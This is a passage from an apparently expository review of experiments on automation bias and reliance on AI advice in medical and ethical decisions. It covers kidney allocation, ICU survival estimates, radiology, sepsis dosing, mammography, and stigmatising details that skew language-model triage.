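The 2022 result fits both explanations. An experiment could help separate them by telling some participants that the prediction ignores disease stage. If people had been treating the prediction as a summary, these participants should return to giving disease stage its earlier weight. If the row had only reminded people to think about survival, the added information should make little difference. Narayanan and colleagues say they have no definite answer on how people process predictions, and they leave the effect of explaining a prediction to future work.

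### Recommendations from an AI with different values

People who see a survival prediction still have to decide how much survival should count compared with waiting time or past donation. A recommendation to give the kidney to a particular patient already includes a weighting of these factors, so people's willingness to follow it may depend on whether they agree with that weighting.

In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this with another randomised experiment on kidney allocation. Some workers received no recommendations, while others received them from an AI with values either similar or dissimilar to their own.

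The dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect on people's decisions. However, when people disagreed with the AI's choice, they were more likely to switch to it if the AI was similar to them. These results seem to conflict, but the overall effect also depends on how often people disagree with the AI in the first place:

share of decisions changed = disagreement rate × switching rate

The invented figures below count switches as a share of disagreements and assume that nobody abandons a choice that the AI agrees with.

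| Invented example, 100 decisions | Similar AI | Dissimilar AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI disagree at first | 10 | 50 |
| Switching rate | 40% | 20% |
| Decisions changed | 4 | 10 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 94 | 60 |

When they disagree with an AI, people in this example are twice as likely to switch to its choice if it is the similar AI. But they disagree with the dissimilar AI five times as often, so the dissimilar AI changes more than twice as many decisions. As with the radiologists and the knee scans, most of the final agreement with the similar AI existed before it gave any advice.

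People may have switched more often for the similar AI because they trust an AI more when it shares their values, but the difference could also come from which cases they and the AI disagreed on. An AI that weighs the facts almost as a person does will disagree with them mostly on close calls, such as a pair of patients whom the person would score at 51 and 49 points. A dissimilar AI will also disagree when the person has a strong preference, such as 80 points to 20. People would then switch more often for the similar AI even if they gave both AIs' advice the same weight. A fair comparison would use disagreements in which people's own preferences were equally strong.

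Narayanan and colleagues found that the effect came from the values the AI displayed through its recommendations, not from people perceiving the AI as similar to themselves. In the doctoral dissertation *Building Human-Aware AI*, Narayanan (2026) reports that people relied more on an AI when its behavior showed that it shared their values, but not when it merely claimed to share them. Adding "this system shares your values" to the screen would therefore probably not make people follow the system's recommendations more often.

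It is also unclear whether a similar or a dissimilar AI would be better. A similar AI might catch slips, such as when someone misreads a waiting time and picks a patient they would not otherwise have chosen. A dissimilar AI may instead lead people to choices that reflect values they do not hold. In the invented example, this could happen with as many as 10 of 100 kidneys. Counting switches could not distinguish these cases from ones where the person reconsidered and found the AI's choice better.

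### How people reason about these choices

These experiments treat a person's values as a set of weights that advice might change. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, found that people's reasoning is often messier than that. Between January and July 2024, they interviewed 20 members of the US public about which patient features should matter in kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices between pairs of patients.

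For half of the participants, equal changes in a feature did not always matter equally. Some used thresholds, for example. A hypothetical participant might care about survival only if it falls below 50%. That person would treat 72% and 98% as equally good, so no prediction in the 2022 experiment would have given them a reason to prefer one patient over the other. A model in which each extra percentage point counts equally would misrepresent this person, even if it described the average participant well.

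Some participants also simplified the decision by ignoring features, and some gave patients points for each favorable feature and compared the totals. This suggests a simpler explanation for the effect of equal predictions. Four facts are harder to consider together than three, so a worker who sees a survival prediction may ignore one of the other facts. That would change the weights even if the worker had not inferred anything about what the prediction included or come to care more about survival.

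Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Some said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patient. Such random variation cannot easily explain the 2022 result, since it should affect people with and without a prediction alike, but it does make a single person's switch harder to interpret. If someone switches from patient C to patient D after the AI recommends D, the AI may have persuaded them, or they may have been about to reconsider anyway. The 2023 experiment helps with this by including a group that received no recommendations, which shows how people choose without the AI's influence.

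The interviews can reveal kinds of reasoning that a table of choices would not, but 20 people are too few to show how common each kind is. People may also give reasons that had little to do with their choice. When asked about AI, 13 participants thought it could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

### Limits of these experiments

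The choices in these experiments were hypothetical. Mechanical Turk workers are paid for finishing the task, and a worker who wants to finish quickly can follow the largest number on the screen. Narayanan and colleagues (2022) removed workers who gave inconsistent answers, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the rest were engaged or would choose the same way in real life. Workers may also have imagined different situations. For example, someone who assumed that another kidney would arrive the next week would have less reason to worry about the patient who had to wait.

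The experiments are weak evidence of how closely a transplant surgeon would follow a prediction. A surgeon may know how well patients usually do on dialysis, or doubt that a survival model can distinguish a patient with 88% predicted survival from one with 92%. The workers had no such background and no way to check the prediction.

These choices also have no correct answer. If a nurse accepts a low urgency rating for a patient who is having a stroke, later events show that the rating was wrong. But no later event can show that a worker was wrong to give the kidney to the patient with the better chance of survival instead of the one who has waited five years. Researchers can therefore measure how much a prediction changes people's choices, but not whether people rely on it appropriately.

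A partial substitute would be to ask people to state their rule beforehand, then check whether they follow it more or less closely after seeing the AI's advice. This would catch some mistakes, but someone who says waiting time should come first and then gives the kidney to a past donor may have decided the rule was wrong. Some of Keswani's participants changed their minds in this way while talking through the cases.

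## Experiments on how far clinicians move toward a prediction

Clinicians can check a prediction against their own training and a patient's record, unlike the online workers who allocated hypothetical kidneys. Three experiments measured how far physicians shifted their judgments of survival, chest X-rays and cancer treatments toward an AI's prediction. Physicians shifted toward the prediction in all three, but only the X-ray experiment could show whether they were right to do so.

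### Survival estimates and a shortage of beds

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) had 32 physicians make hypothetical decisions about rationing intensive care. All worked in the department of anaesthesia and intensive care at the Medical University of Vienna. Eleven were staff physicians and 21 were residents, doctors still training in their specialty. Between December 2021 and June 2022, each reviewed the anonymised records of 59 real patients who had been critically ill on ordinary wards.

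For each patient, the physician first estimated the chance of survival with intensive care. The physician then saw a survival estimate that supposedly came from a machine learning system, looked at the record again and gave a second estimate. Finally, the physician chose intensive care or palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms. Physicians were told that the pandemic had made resources scarce, but not how many beds were free. They had four hours for all 59 patients, or about four minutes each.

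The median weight on advice was 0.33, or a third of the way to the software's estimate. In 30% of cases the weight was 0, and in the rest the median was 0.5. Laxar and colleagues conclude that physicians tended either to dismiss the advice or to move about halfway toward it. They interpret a weight of 0 as no change, but they limited the measure to values between 0 and 1, so the cases with a weight of 0 may include some in which physicians moved away from the advice.

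On average, physicians moved their survival estimates 5.38 percentage points toward the advice, which the paper also reports as 34% of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. These figures imply that the first estimates were about 16 points from the advice on average. A physician who started at 60%, saw advice of 44% and moved by the average amount would end up just below 55%.

Laxar and colleagues note that people in other experiments give advice an average weight of about 0.3, so these physicians treated the supposed AI much as people treat advice in general. Yet at the end of the session, they rated their trust in the software at a median of only 4 out of 10. Physicians who reported more trust moved further toward its predictions, and their ratings of how much the software had influenced them were an even better guide to how far they had moved.

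The researchers deliberately made the task tiring because they expected exhausted physicians to rely more on the software. Physicians sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but the weight they gave the advice stayed the same. Residents gave it a median weight of 0.37 and fully qualified specialists 0.25, but with so few physicians, this difference could easily be due to chance.

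Some of the movement may have had nothing to do with the advice. Every physician saw the advice and then looked at the record again before revising their estimate. If a physician noticed something new in the record and moved toward the advice for that reason, that would still count as influence. A comparison group that rated the patients twice without advice would have shown how much estimates change anyway.

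### Explanations that raised trust but not reliance

For a given patient, every physician saw the same preset estimate, and the researchers randomly assigned whether an explanation came with it. The physicians believed they were working with two AI systems, only one of which explained its estimates. The explanation was a chart of the factors supposedly behind the estimate, but some of those factors were fictional, and the researchers had generated all the values at random.

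The median weight physicians gave the advice was not detectably different with an explanation (0.31) than without one (0.35). In February 2023, at least seven months after the sessions, the researchers asked them how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system that explained its advice and 4 to the other. This suggests that an explanation can make software seem more trustworthy without making people follow it more. However, after so many months, some physicians may have been reporting their opinion of explanations in general.

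Laxar and colleagues suggest that physicians doubted some of the factors in the chart, or had too little time to study it. Another possible reason is that the random values could not help a physician tell a good estimate from a bad one. A good explanation should help physicians rely more on good advice and less on bad advice, which could improve their decisions without changing the average weight they give to advice. The study could not have detected such an improvement, because it measured how much the advice influenced physicians, not whether it made them more accurate. It also had too few participants to rule out a small effect on reliance, as the researchers had planned it to detect a difference of 0.2.

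### From a survival estimate to a bed

A change of 5 points matters only if it affects who gets treated. Laxar and colleagues therefore modelled how a physician's revised estimate related to the choice of intensive care:

| Revised survival estimate | Chance that the physician chose intensive care |
|---|---|
| 30.4% | 5% |
| 50.6% | 50% |
| 70.8% | 95% |

The chance of admission rises steeply around the middle of this range. According to the model, increasing an estimate from 50.6% to 56% would raise the patient's chance of admission from 50% to about 69%. The same increase for a patient rated at 85% would make almost no difference, because physicians admitted nearly all such patients.

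These figures compare patients with different ratings. They do not show how many admissions the advice changed, because physicians chose between intensive care and palliative care only once, after seeing the advice. Physicians also never had to pick one patient over another. With no stated number of beds, a physician could have admitted all 59, and the 50% mark reflects how scarce each physician imagined beds to be.

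### Radiologists who moved toward a better reader

Agarwal and colleagues, who described the double counting problem, checked whether the AI's advice was better than the physicians' own estimates, which the Vienna researchers did not do. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford University's hospital. They gave a probability for each of several abnormalities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the reading, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

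The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that uses only the X-ray image. Before the experiment, the radiologists learned how accurate it was, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists at another hospital. This standard is only expert opinion, but many chest conditions have no definitive test.

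Most participants read each X-ray only once. To see how the AI changed an individual's judgment, the researchers had 33 radiologists read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient's X-rays. Another 35 radiologists read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18% but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history improved their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal reasoner who combined both sources would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

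The average effect was zero because gains and losses offset each other. The AI helped when its predicted probability of an abnormality was close to zero, and did harm when that probability was in the middle of the scale. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with it, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

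### Too little weight, and on the wrong evidence

Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI to estimate how they combined its evidence with their own. The model that fitted best was:

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × log-odds without AI + 0.26 × log of the AI's factor

The AI's factor is the one from the earlier formula, without the adjustment for what the radiologist already knows. If the radiologist's evidence and the AI's were independent, both weights should be 1. Radiologists gave their own reading almost its full weight but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it should have had, a pattern that Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

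Whether this is too much or too little movement depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the clinician's. In the earlier example, a clinician starts at 25% and sees a result with a factor of 4. If she reasoned like the average radiologist, she would end at 35%. That is well below the correct 57% if the AI's evidence is independent of hers, but slightly above the correct 31% if the AI has already used everything she saw.

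A radiologist can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients, and she puts the chance at 40% for one of them. The AI, which has used everything she saw and more, puts it at 30%, so she should lower her estimate to 30%. But 30% is three times the base rate, so taken alone it is evidence that the abnormality is present. If she adds that evidence to her own using the weights above, her estimate rises to about 50%. Similarly, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' estimates rose on average, while an ideal reasoner's would have fallen.

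In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues divide the readings by what the AI's prediction added. In about 25% of readings, its evidence was at least as strong as it appeared by itself, and seeing it brought radiologists 11 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In 54%, the prediction added less than it appeared to, and radiologists ended up 3 points further away. In the remaining 22%, the correct adjustment was in the opposite direction from the one the AI's prediction suggested, and radiologists ended up 4 points further away. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel out.

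The estimated weights depend on the assumption that a radiologist's earlier reading captures everything they saw in the X-ray that the AI also used. Triage differs from reading chest X-rays because the clinician can see the patient, while the software often works from the record. The clinician's information might therefore overlap less with the AI's, and giving the AI too little weight would then be the more serious mistake.

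### Dividing the cases instead

If radiologists combine evidence badly, a hospital might do better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases for one type of abnormality, cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions.

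An ideal reasoner would use the AI's predictions much more often, so the argument for dividing cases between the AI and radiologists depends on the radiologists' mistakes and would weaken if training could correct them. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might read the remaining cases differently if they knew the AI had already taken the easy ones.

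Two of the researchers have since tested rules for dividing cases between people and AI outside medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction in those uncertain cases brought a negligible gain, whereas in the radiology experiment people did better without it.

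The August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* describes experiments on online fact-checking. The plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants. People again gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and less because they doubted the AI's. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. If clinicians are similar, showing them how often they are wrong may help more than telling them how good the software is.

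### Choosing a cancer treatment

The physicians in these experiments could form their own view from a record or an image. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) instead set a model's predictions against the results of a clinical trial. The study recruited 32 physicians from two academic institutions between January and April 2023. Half were internal medicine residents, and the rest were blood and cancer specialists, most of them still in training. All 12 scenarios described a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but his fitness, kidney and lung disease, and genetic risk varied.

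Hussain and colleagues asked physicians to choose between "treatment red" and "treatment blue" at each of several steps. The physicians first saw the results of a simulated randomised trial, in which red always gave better survival with similar side effects. They then saw a simulated model's predictions of the patient's survival and side effects under each treatment. After that, they learned whether the model's training data had included similar patients and how well it had performed in outside tests.

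When the model agreed with the trial, physicians were more confident in their choice. When it predicted no survival benefit from red, most of them usually switched to blue:

| Scenario | Did the trial cover such patients? | Side effects the model predicted | Switched to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Similar to the trial | 66% |
| D | Yes | Worse with red | 88% |
| K | No | Similar to the trial | 72% |

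They switched before learning anything about the model's quality. In scenario K, they then learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients. Their confidence fell, but only 3 of the 32 changed treatment again.

Hussain and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, and they may be right, since physicians acted on a model they knew almost nothing about. The switch could also be sensible. A trial's result is an average, and a treatment that helps most patients may not help one whose cancer has high-risk genetic changes. In scenario K, the trial had excluded patients like this one too, so the warning about the model gave physicians little reason to go back to red. The same message reported good results from outside tests, and two of the six physicians interviewed cited the model's performance as a reason not to worry.

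In a similar scenario where the model predicted worse side effects with blue, 28% of physicians changed their choice after reading the warning. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model more persuasive.

Physicians may have responded to information about the model's quality without understanding it. In three scenarios, they also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's results in a matched group of patients. Their confidence rose if it had and fell if it had not, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the procedure afterwards.

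### Too much or too little

| | Movement toward the AI | Standard for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laxar and colleagues | Closed 34% of the average gap | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Closed 18% of the average gap | Verdict of five specialists |
| Hussain and colleagues | Up to 88% switched treatment | None, because the data were simulated |

Only the radiology experiment can show whether people moved too far toward the prediction. Participants generally gave the AI's evidence too little weight, but they moved too far when their own reading already included most of that evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also treats this overlap between the AI's evidence and the person's own as central to whether AI helps or harms a decision.

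In Vienna, moving a third of the way toward the preset estimates may have been too much if those estimates mostly reflected facts that physicians had already read in the record, but it was too little if the estimates were much more accurate than the physicians' own. Comparing both sets of estimates with what happened to the 59 patients would have helped only in part, because the physicians were estimating survival with intensive care, and some of the patients may never have received it.

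The cancer experiment's results are not comparable with those of the other two, because it measured switches between two treatments rather than shifts in a probability. Its physicians seem to have relied on the model much more heavily, but a physician who only slightly prefers red can switch after a small change of mind, just as a few points could decide whether a patient in Vienna got a bed. The physicians also had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the model, because the treatments were identified only by colour and everything they knew about them came from a few charts. An oncologist who had prescribed both drugs for years would have more reason to keep to her first choice.

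## Experiments with wrong or biased advice

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists emergency patient triage systems among its high-risk uses of AI. Developers must build these systems so that a person can oversee, override and stop them. They must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

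Teaching people about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. When Skitka taught students about the bias, they followed fewer false instructions but missed just as many events that the aid had failed to flag. Sánchez describes a newer trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. To measure how often a human overseer catches bad advice, researchers have to know which advice is bad, so most of them insert it deliberately.

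### Advice biased against some patients

van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, had participants triage simulated pandemic patients together with an AI agent, which gave advice and extra information about each patient. In one condition the advice was sound, and in the other it was biased. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would neutralise the bias. They concluded that participants "may not be sufficiently in control" to do so, and they called the study exploratory.

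van der Stigchel (2021), in *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a master's thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, puts it more firmly: participants were not resilient to the bias. The cautious version is the safer one to rely on. The thesis adds that the agent gave no explanations, so the experiment leaves open whether an explanation would have exposed the bias.

Biased advice is harder to catch than a single blunder because each piece of it can look reasonable. If an AI wrongly downgrades 20% of patients from one group and 10% of everyone else, a nurse who sees 30 patients from each group would see, on average, six wrong downgrades in the first and three in the second. But if the AI wrongly downgraded 15% of both groups, a gap of three or more would still occur by chance about 36% of the time. Triage nurses also often don't learn which downgrades were wrong. Even a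 careful nurse would therefore probably miss this bias, though a hospital could find it by auditing thousands of records.

Biased AI advice can also give clinicians a bias they did not start with. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), biased recommendations led both clinicians and laypeople to call the police more often in mental-health emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men.

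*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of sharing pandemic triage with an AI. Participants played a physician who had too few beds and a rapid influx of patients. They felt more engaged, had more control and kept closer to ethical guidelines when the AI advised them, or when they handed it only some of the patients, than when it triaged everyone. The researchers did not plant bad advice, so the study does not show whether the extra control would have helped participants catch it. They also warn that the control people feel can differ from the control they have.

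### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic of these experiments, held in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each visited six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin, the vital-signs monitor and paper chart were like those on a real ward, and a researcher acted as the bedside nurse.

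For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed doses that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's recommendations, and the physician chose again. At both points the physician could ask for a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if already senior. The researchers had told physicians beforehand that the AI, which did not exist, had performed well on past records but had not been tested on new patients.

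Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the system. After choosing their final doses, the physicians said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

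| After seeing the advice | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI's dose | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in noradrenaline dose (mcg per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Physicians stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%) and let 13 through. They asked for another opinion in seven of those 13 cases and neither stopped nor questioned the other six. The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure counts requests for another opinion as rejections, which assumes that the colleague would have stepped in. The 83% figure is the better guide for a night shift with no senior physician nearby. Junior physicians asked for another opinion much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that gave juniors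 such a tool without support would remove the check they used most.

The 29% refusal rate for safe advice is harder to judge. Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. Some of them may therefore have had good reasons to refuse a dose that other specialists considered safe, though at least some of the refusals were probably needless.

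A physician can also reject an unsafe dose and still move toward it. Festor and colleagues found no clear difference in the weight physicians gave to safe and unsafe recommendations, but the same weight produces a larger change when the recommendation is more extreme. For example, a physician who starts at 0.10, sees advice of 0.50 and gives it a weight of 0.2 ends at 0.18, nearly doubling the dose, yet would truthfully report having rejected the AI's suggestion. The noradrenaline results fit this pattern, but fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice. The physicians who moved furthest toward unsafe doses also tended to be those who asked for help, which would limit the harm where help is available.

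For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then used a script to try up to three times to change the physician's decision. Only two of the 38 physicians changed their minds, both juniors who had meant to stop the unsafe dose but then accepted it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the person arguing might be a trusted colleague who doesn't have to follow a script. A real nurse might also notice the mistake, which the experiment did not test.

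### What the physicians looked at

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard against bad advice, on the theory that clinicians who see the reasons will notice when they make no sense. In the simulated ward, the screen displayed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation. One described how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the risk of death. The other two listed the five most influential facts about the patient and the three past cases that had most shaped the advice. The researchers created both the recommendations and the explanations.

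*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking glasses to count how often physicians' gaze settled on each part of the room. The glasses worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per patient when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. Physicians looked at the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few physicians, the study could also have missed a real increase of that size, so it does not establish that explanations do not help.

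Festor and colleagues add that physicians looked at the chart, the monitor and the patient no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They interpret this to mean that physicians weren't trying to work out what had gone wrong. But the physicians had examined the patient and chosen a dose only minutes earlier, so when the AI suggested a very different dose, they could reject it by comparing the two numbers.

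Choosing a dose before seeing the AI's would then be a more important safeguard than the explanation. A physician who sees the AI's dose first has no dose of their own to compare it with, and may have to look for the mistake in the explanation.

On average, the physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. The Vienna physicians had similarly reported trusting the system that explained its estimates more, but they did not give its advice more weight.

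### Mammograms with the wrong category

Radiologists caught far fewer errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023). The 27 participants read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI and graded how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
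|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | about 80% | about 20% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In *Do as AI say* (2021), an experiment on diagnostic advice, physicians at all levels of expertise also often did not reject inaccurate advice, and those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with it.

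The fall from 80% to 20% compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, because the radiologists always had a suggestion. Right advice can correct a reader who would have been wrong alone, so it may account for part of the gap. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of these images correctly without help, then wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right advice raised it by 20. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as signals of harm because they don't establish how large the harm would be in practice.

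The order of the cases matters too. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting ten suggestions in a row right, so the opening run gave participants good reason to think the system was much more accurate. When the errors began, nobody told them that anything had changed. A faulty software update could cause a similar drop in accuracy in a hospital, but a stable tool would not change in this way.

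The frequency of errors affects the result even more. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be about 62%. If only 2% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, it would be about 79%. Patients whose radiologists received wrong suggestions would fare just as badly, but there would be far fewer of them.

The intensive care physicians may have done so much better because the researchers had deliberately chosen doses that most specialists would find inappropriate. A wrong grade on a mammogram can be close to the right one, so a reader who is unsure may not find it implausible. The radiologists' results may therefore be better evidence of how clinicians respond to subtle errors, and the physicians' results of how they respond to blatant ones.

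### Time pressure and repeated estimates

Emergency staff usually work under time pressure, which could make them rely more on advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

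The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm time pressure had done when they worked alone. Its wrong estimates also led the experts to change some correct first answers, at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that the review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6 to 11% in other medical fields.

Like a switching rate, this figure depends on what the researchers divide by. If the clinician is right and the AI wrong in eight of 100 decisions, and the clinician defers to the AI in four of those eight, the rate is 4% of all decisions but 50% of the decisions where this could happen. The 50% is a better measure of the clinician as a safeguard, while the 4% is closer to how often patients would be affected.

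Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it left the resulting estimates further from the truth. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. By contrast, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray study gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. Part of the difference may come from study design, because a pathologist may not remember an estimate made two weeks earlier, while a physician remembers one stated a minute ago.

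Weighting two estimates nearly equally can be reasonable, because averaging them is usually better than trusting either one when they are independent and equally accurate. But a person who averages by habit will also move halfway toward an estimate that is badly wrong, and these experts did this more when they had less time to look at the cells.

In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, experienced experts relied on the AI less, and so did those who had been confident when working alone. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a supervisor can't assume that a clinician who is sure of an answer has checked it. The study covers only one task, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance on automation.

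### Following the AI when the evidence is visible

Estimating cells or grading a mammogram is difficult, so people may defer to an AI because they cannot tell who is right. The experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) largely ruled out this explanation. Participants sorted invented tissue samples by a rule they had practised, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice phase. A biased AI gave wrong recommendations on ten of the samples, whose proportions were a fairly close 40 to 60.

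The 85 participants who had the AI's help misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten, compared with 0.69 for the 84 who worked alone. Errors varied so much within the assisted group that it probably included two kinds of people, many who ignored the bad advice and some who followed it nearly every time. Those who made more of these errors also tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

When participants later did the task without the AI, they kept making its mistakes. If clinicians do the same, nurses who have used faulty triage software will keep making its errors after the hospital discovers the fault and switches the software off. But the task was artificial and took very little skill, and nurses have years of other cases to draw on.

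An AI can acquire a bias of this sort from unbalanced training data. Developers have many examples of common conditions and few of rare ones, so a model can be accurate overall but poor at recognising the rare ones. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 50 have a rare emergency. The AI flags 20 of them, along with 10 patients who don't have it. It is right about 96% of patients but misses 60% of the emergencies. A nurse who knows only the 96% figure will be much more reassured than she should be when the AI doesn't flag a patient.

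von Felten and colleagues studied how this kind of imbalance combines with people's base rate neglect. They argue that researchers should look at the two biases together, because an AI without the bias might correct a person's judgment as readily as a biased AI distorts it. A nurse who neglects base rates tends to overestimate the chance of a rare disease after one suggestive sign. An AI that under-detects the disease might cancel that error for one patient and talk the nurse out of a correct suspicion about the next. Its effect on the nurse's average accuracy would not reveal which patients it harmed.

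### One stigmatising detail in the record

All the errors so far were artificial. Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, looked for errors that language models make on their own when they rank emergency patients. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes the method. The researchers took real records from two American academic hospitals and paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. They asked several models which patient should go first. Then they added one detail to the summary of the patient who later got worse and asked again.

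The researchers ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail about patients. With neutral clinical information, the models picked the right patient much more often than chance. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made every model less accurate on both sets of records and reversed the choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies reversed it in up to 9.5%. The results varied a lot between models.

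Some of this might be a reasonable use of information. If frequent visitors were less likely to deteriorate than other patients with the same vital signs, a model that moved them down the queue would be right on average. The test could not measure this benefit, because the researchers added the detail to the patient they already knew would get worse.

The comparison of wordings is better evidence against this objection, because a difference in tone is no reason to treat a patient later. When the researchers expressed the same idea in neutral terms, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions", the models' rate of harmful reversals was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points lower than with the stigmatising version. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a preprint, also reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions.

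Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. A hospital that tested a model only for racial bias could therefore approve one that disadvantages people with a psychiatric history.

No nurse took part in the test, so it shows where bad advice can come from but not whether anyone would follow it. This particular error is worrying because staff often take patients with the same labels less seriously, and human oversight works best when people and software make different mistakes. If a nurse and an AI each wrongly downgraded 10% of urgent patients independently, both would be wrong about only 1%. If the same phrase in the record misled them both, the figure could be as high as 10%, and the nurse would see the AI's agreement as confirmation.

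### Whether planted errors exaggerate the danger

These experiments may make AI look more dangerous than it is. In the mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the simulated ward, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. No hospital should keep a system that performs so badly. Participants also know that no patient will be harmed, and they may assume that researchers would not show them nonsense.

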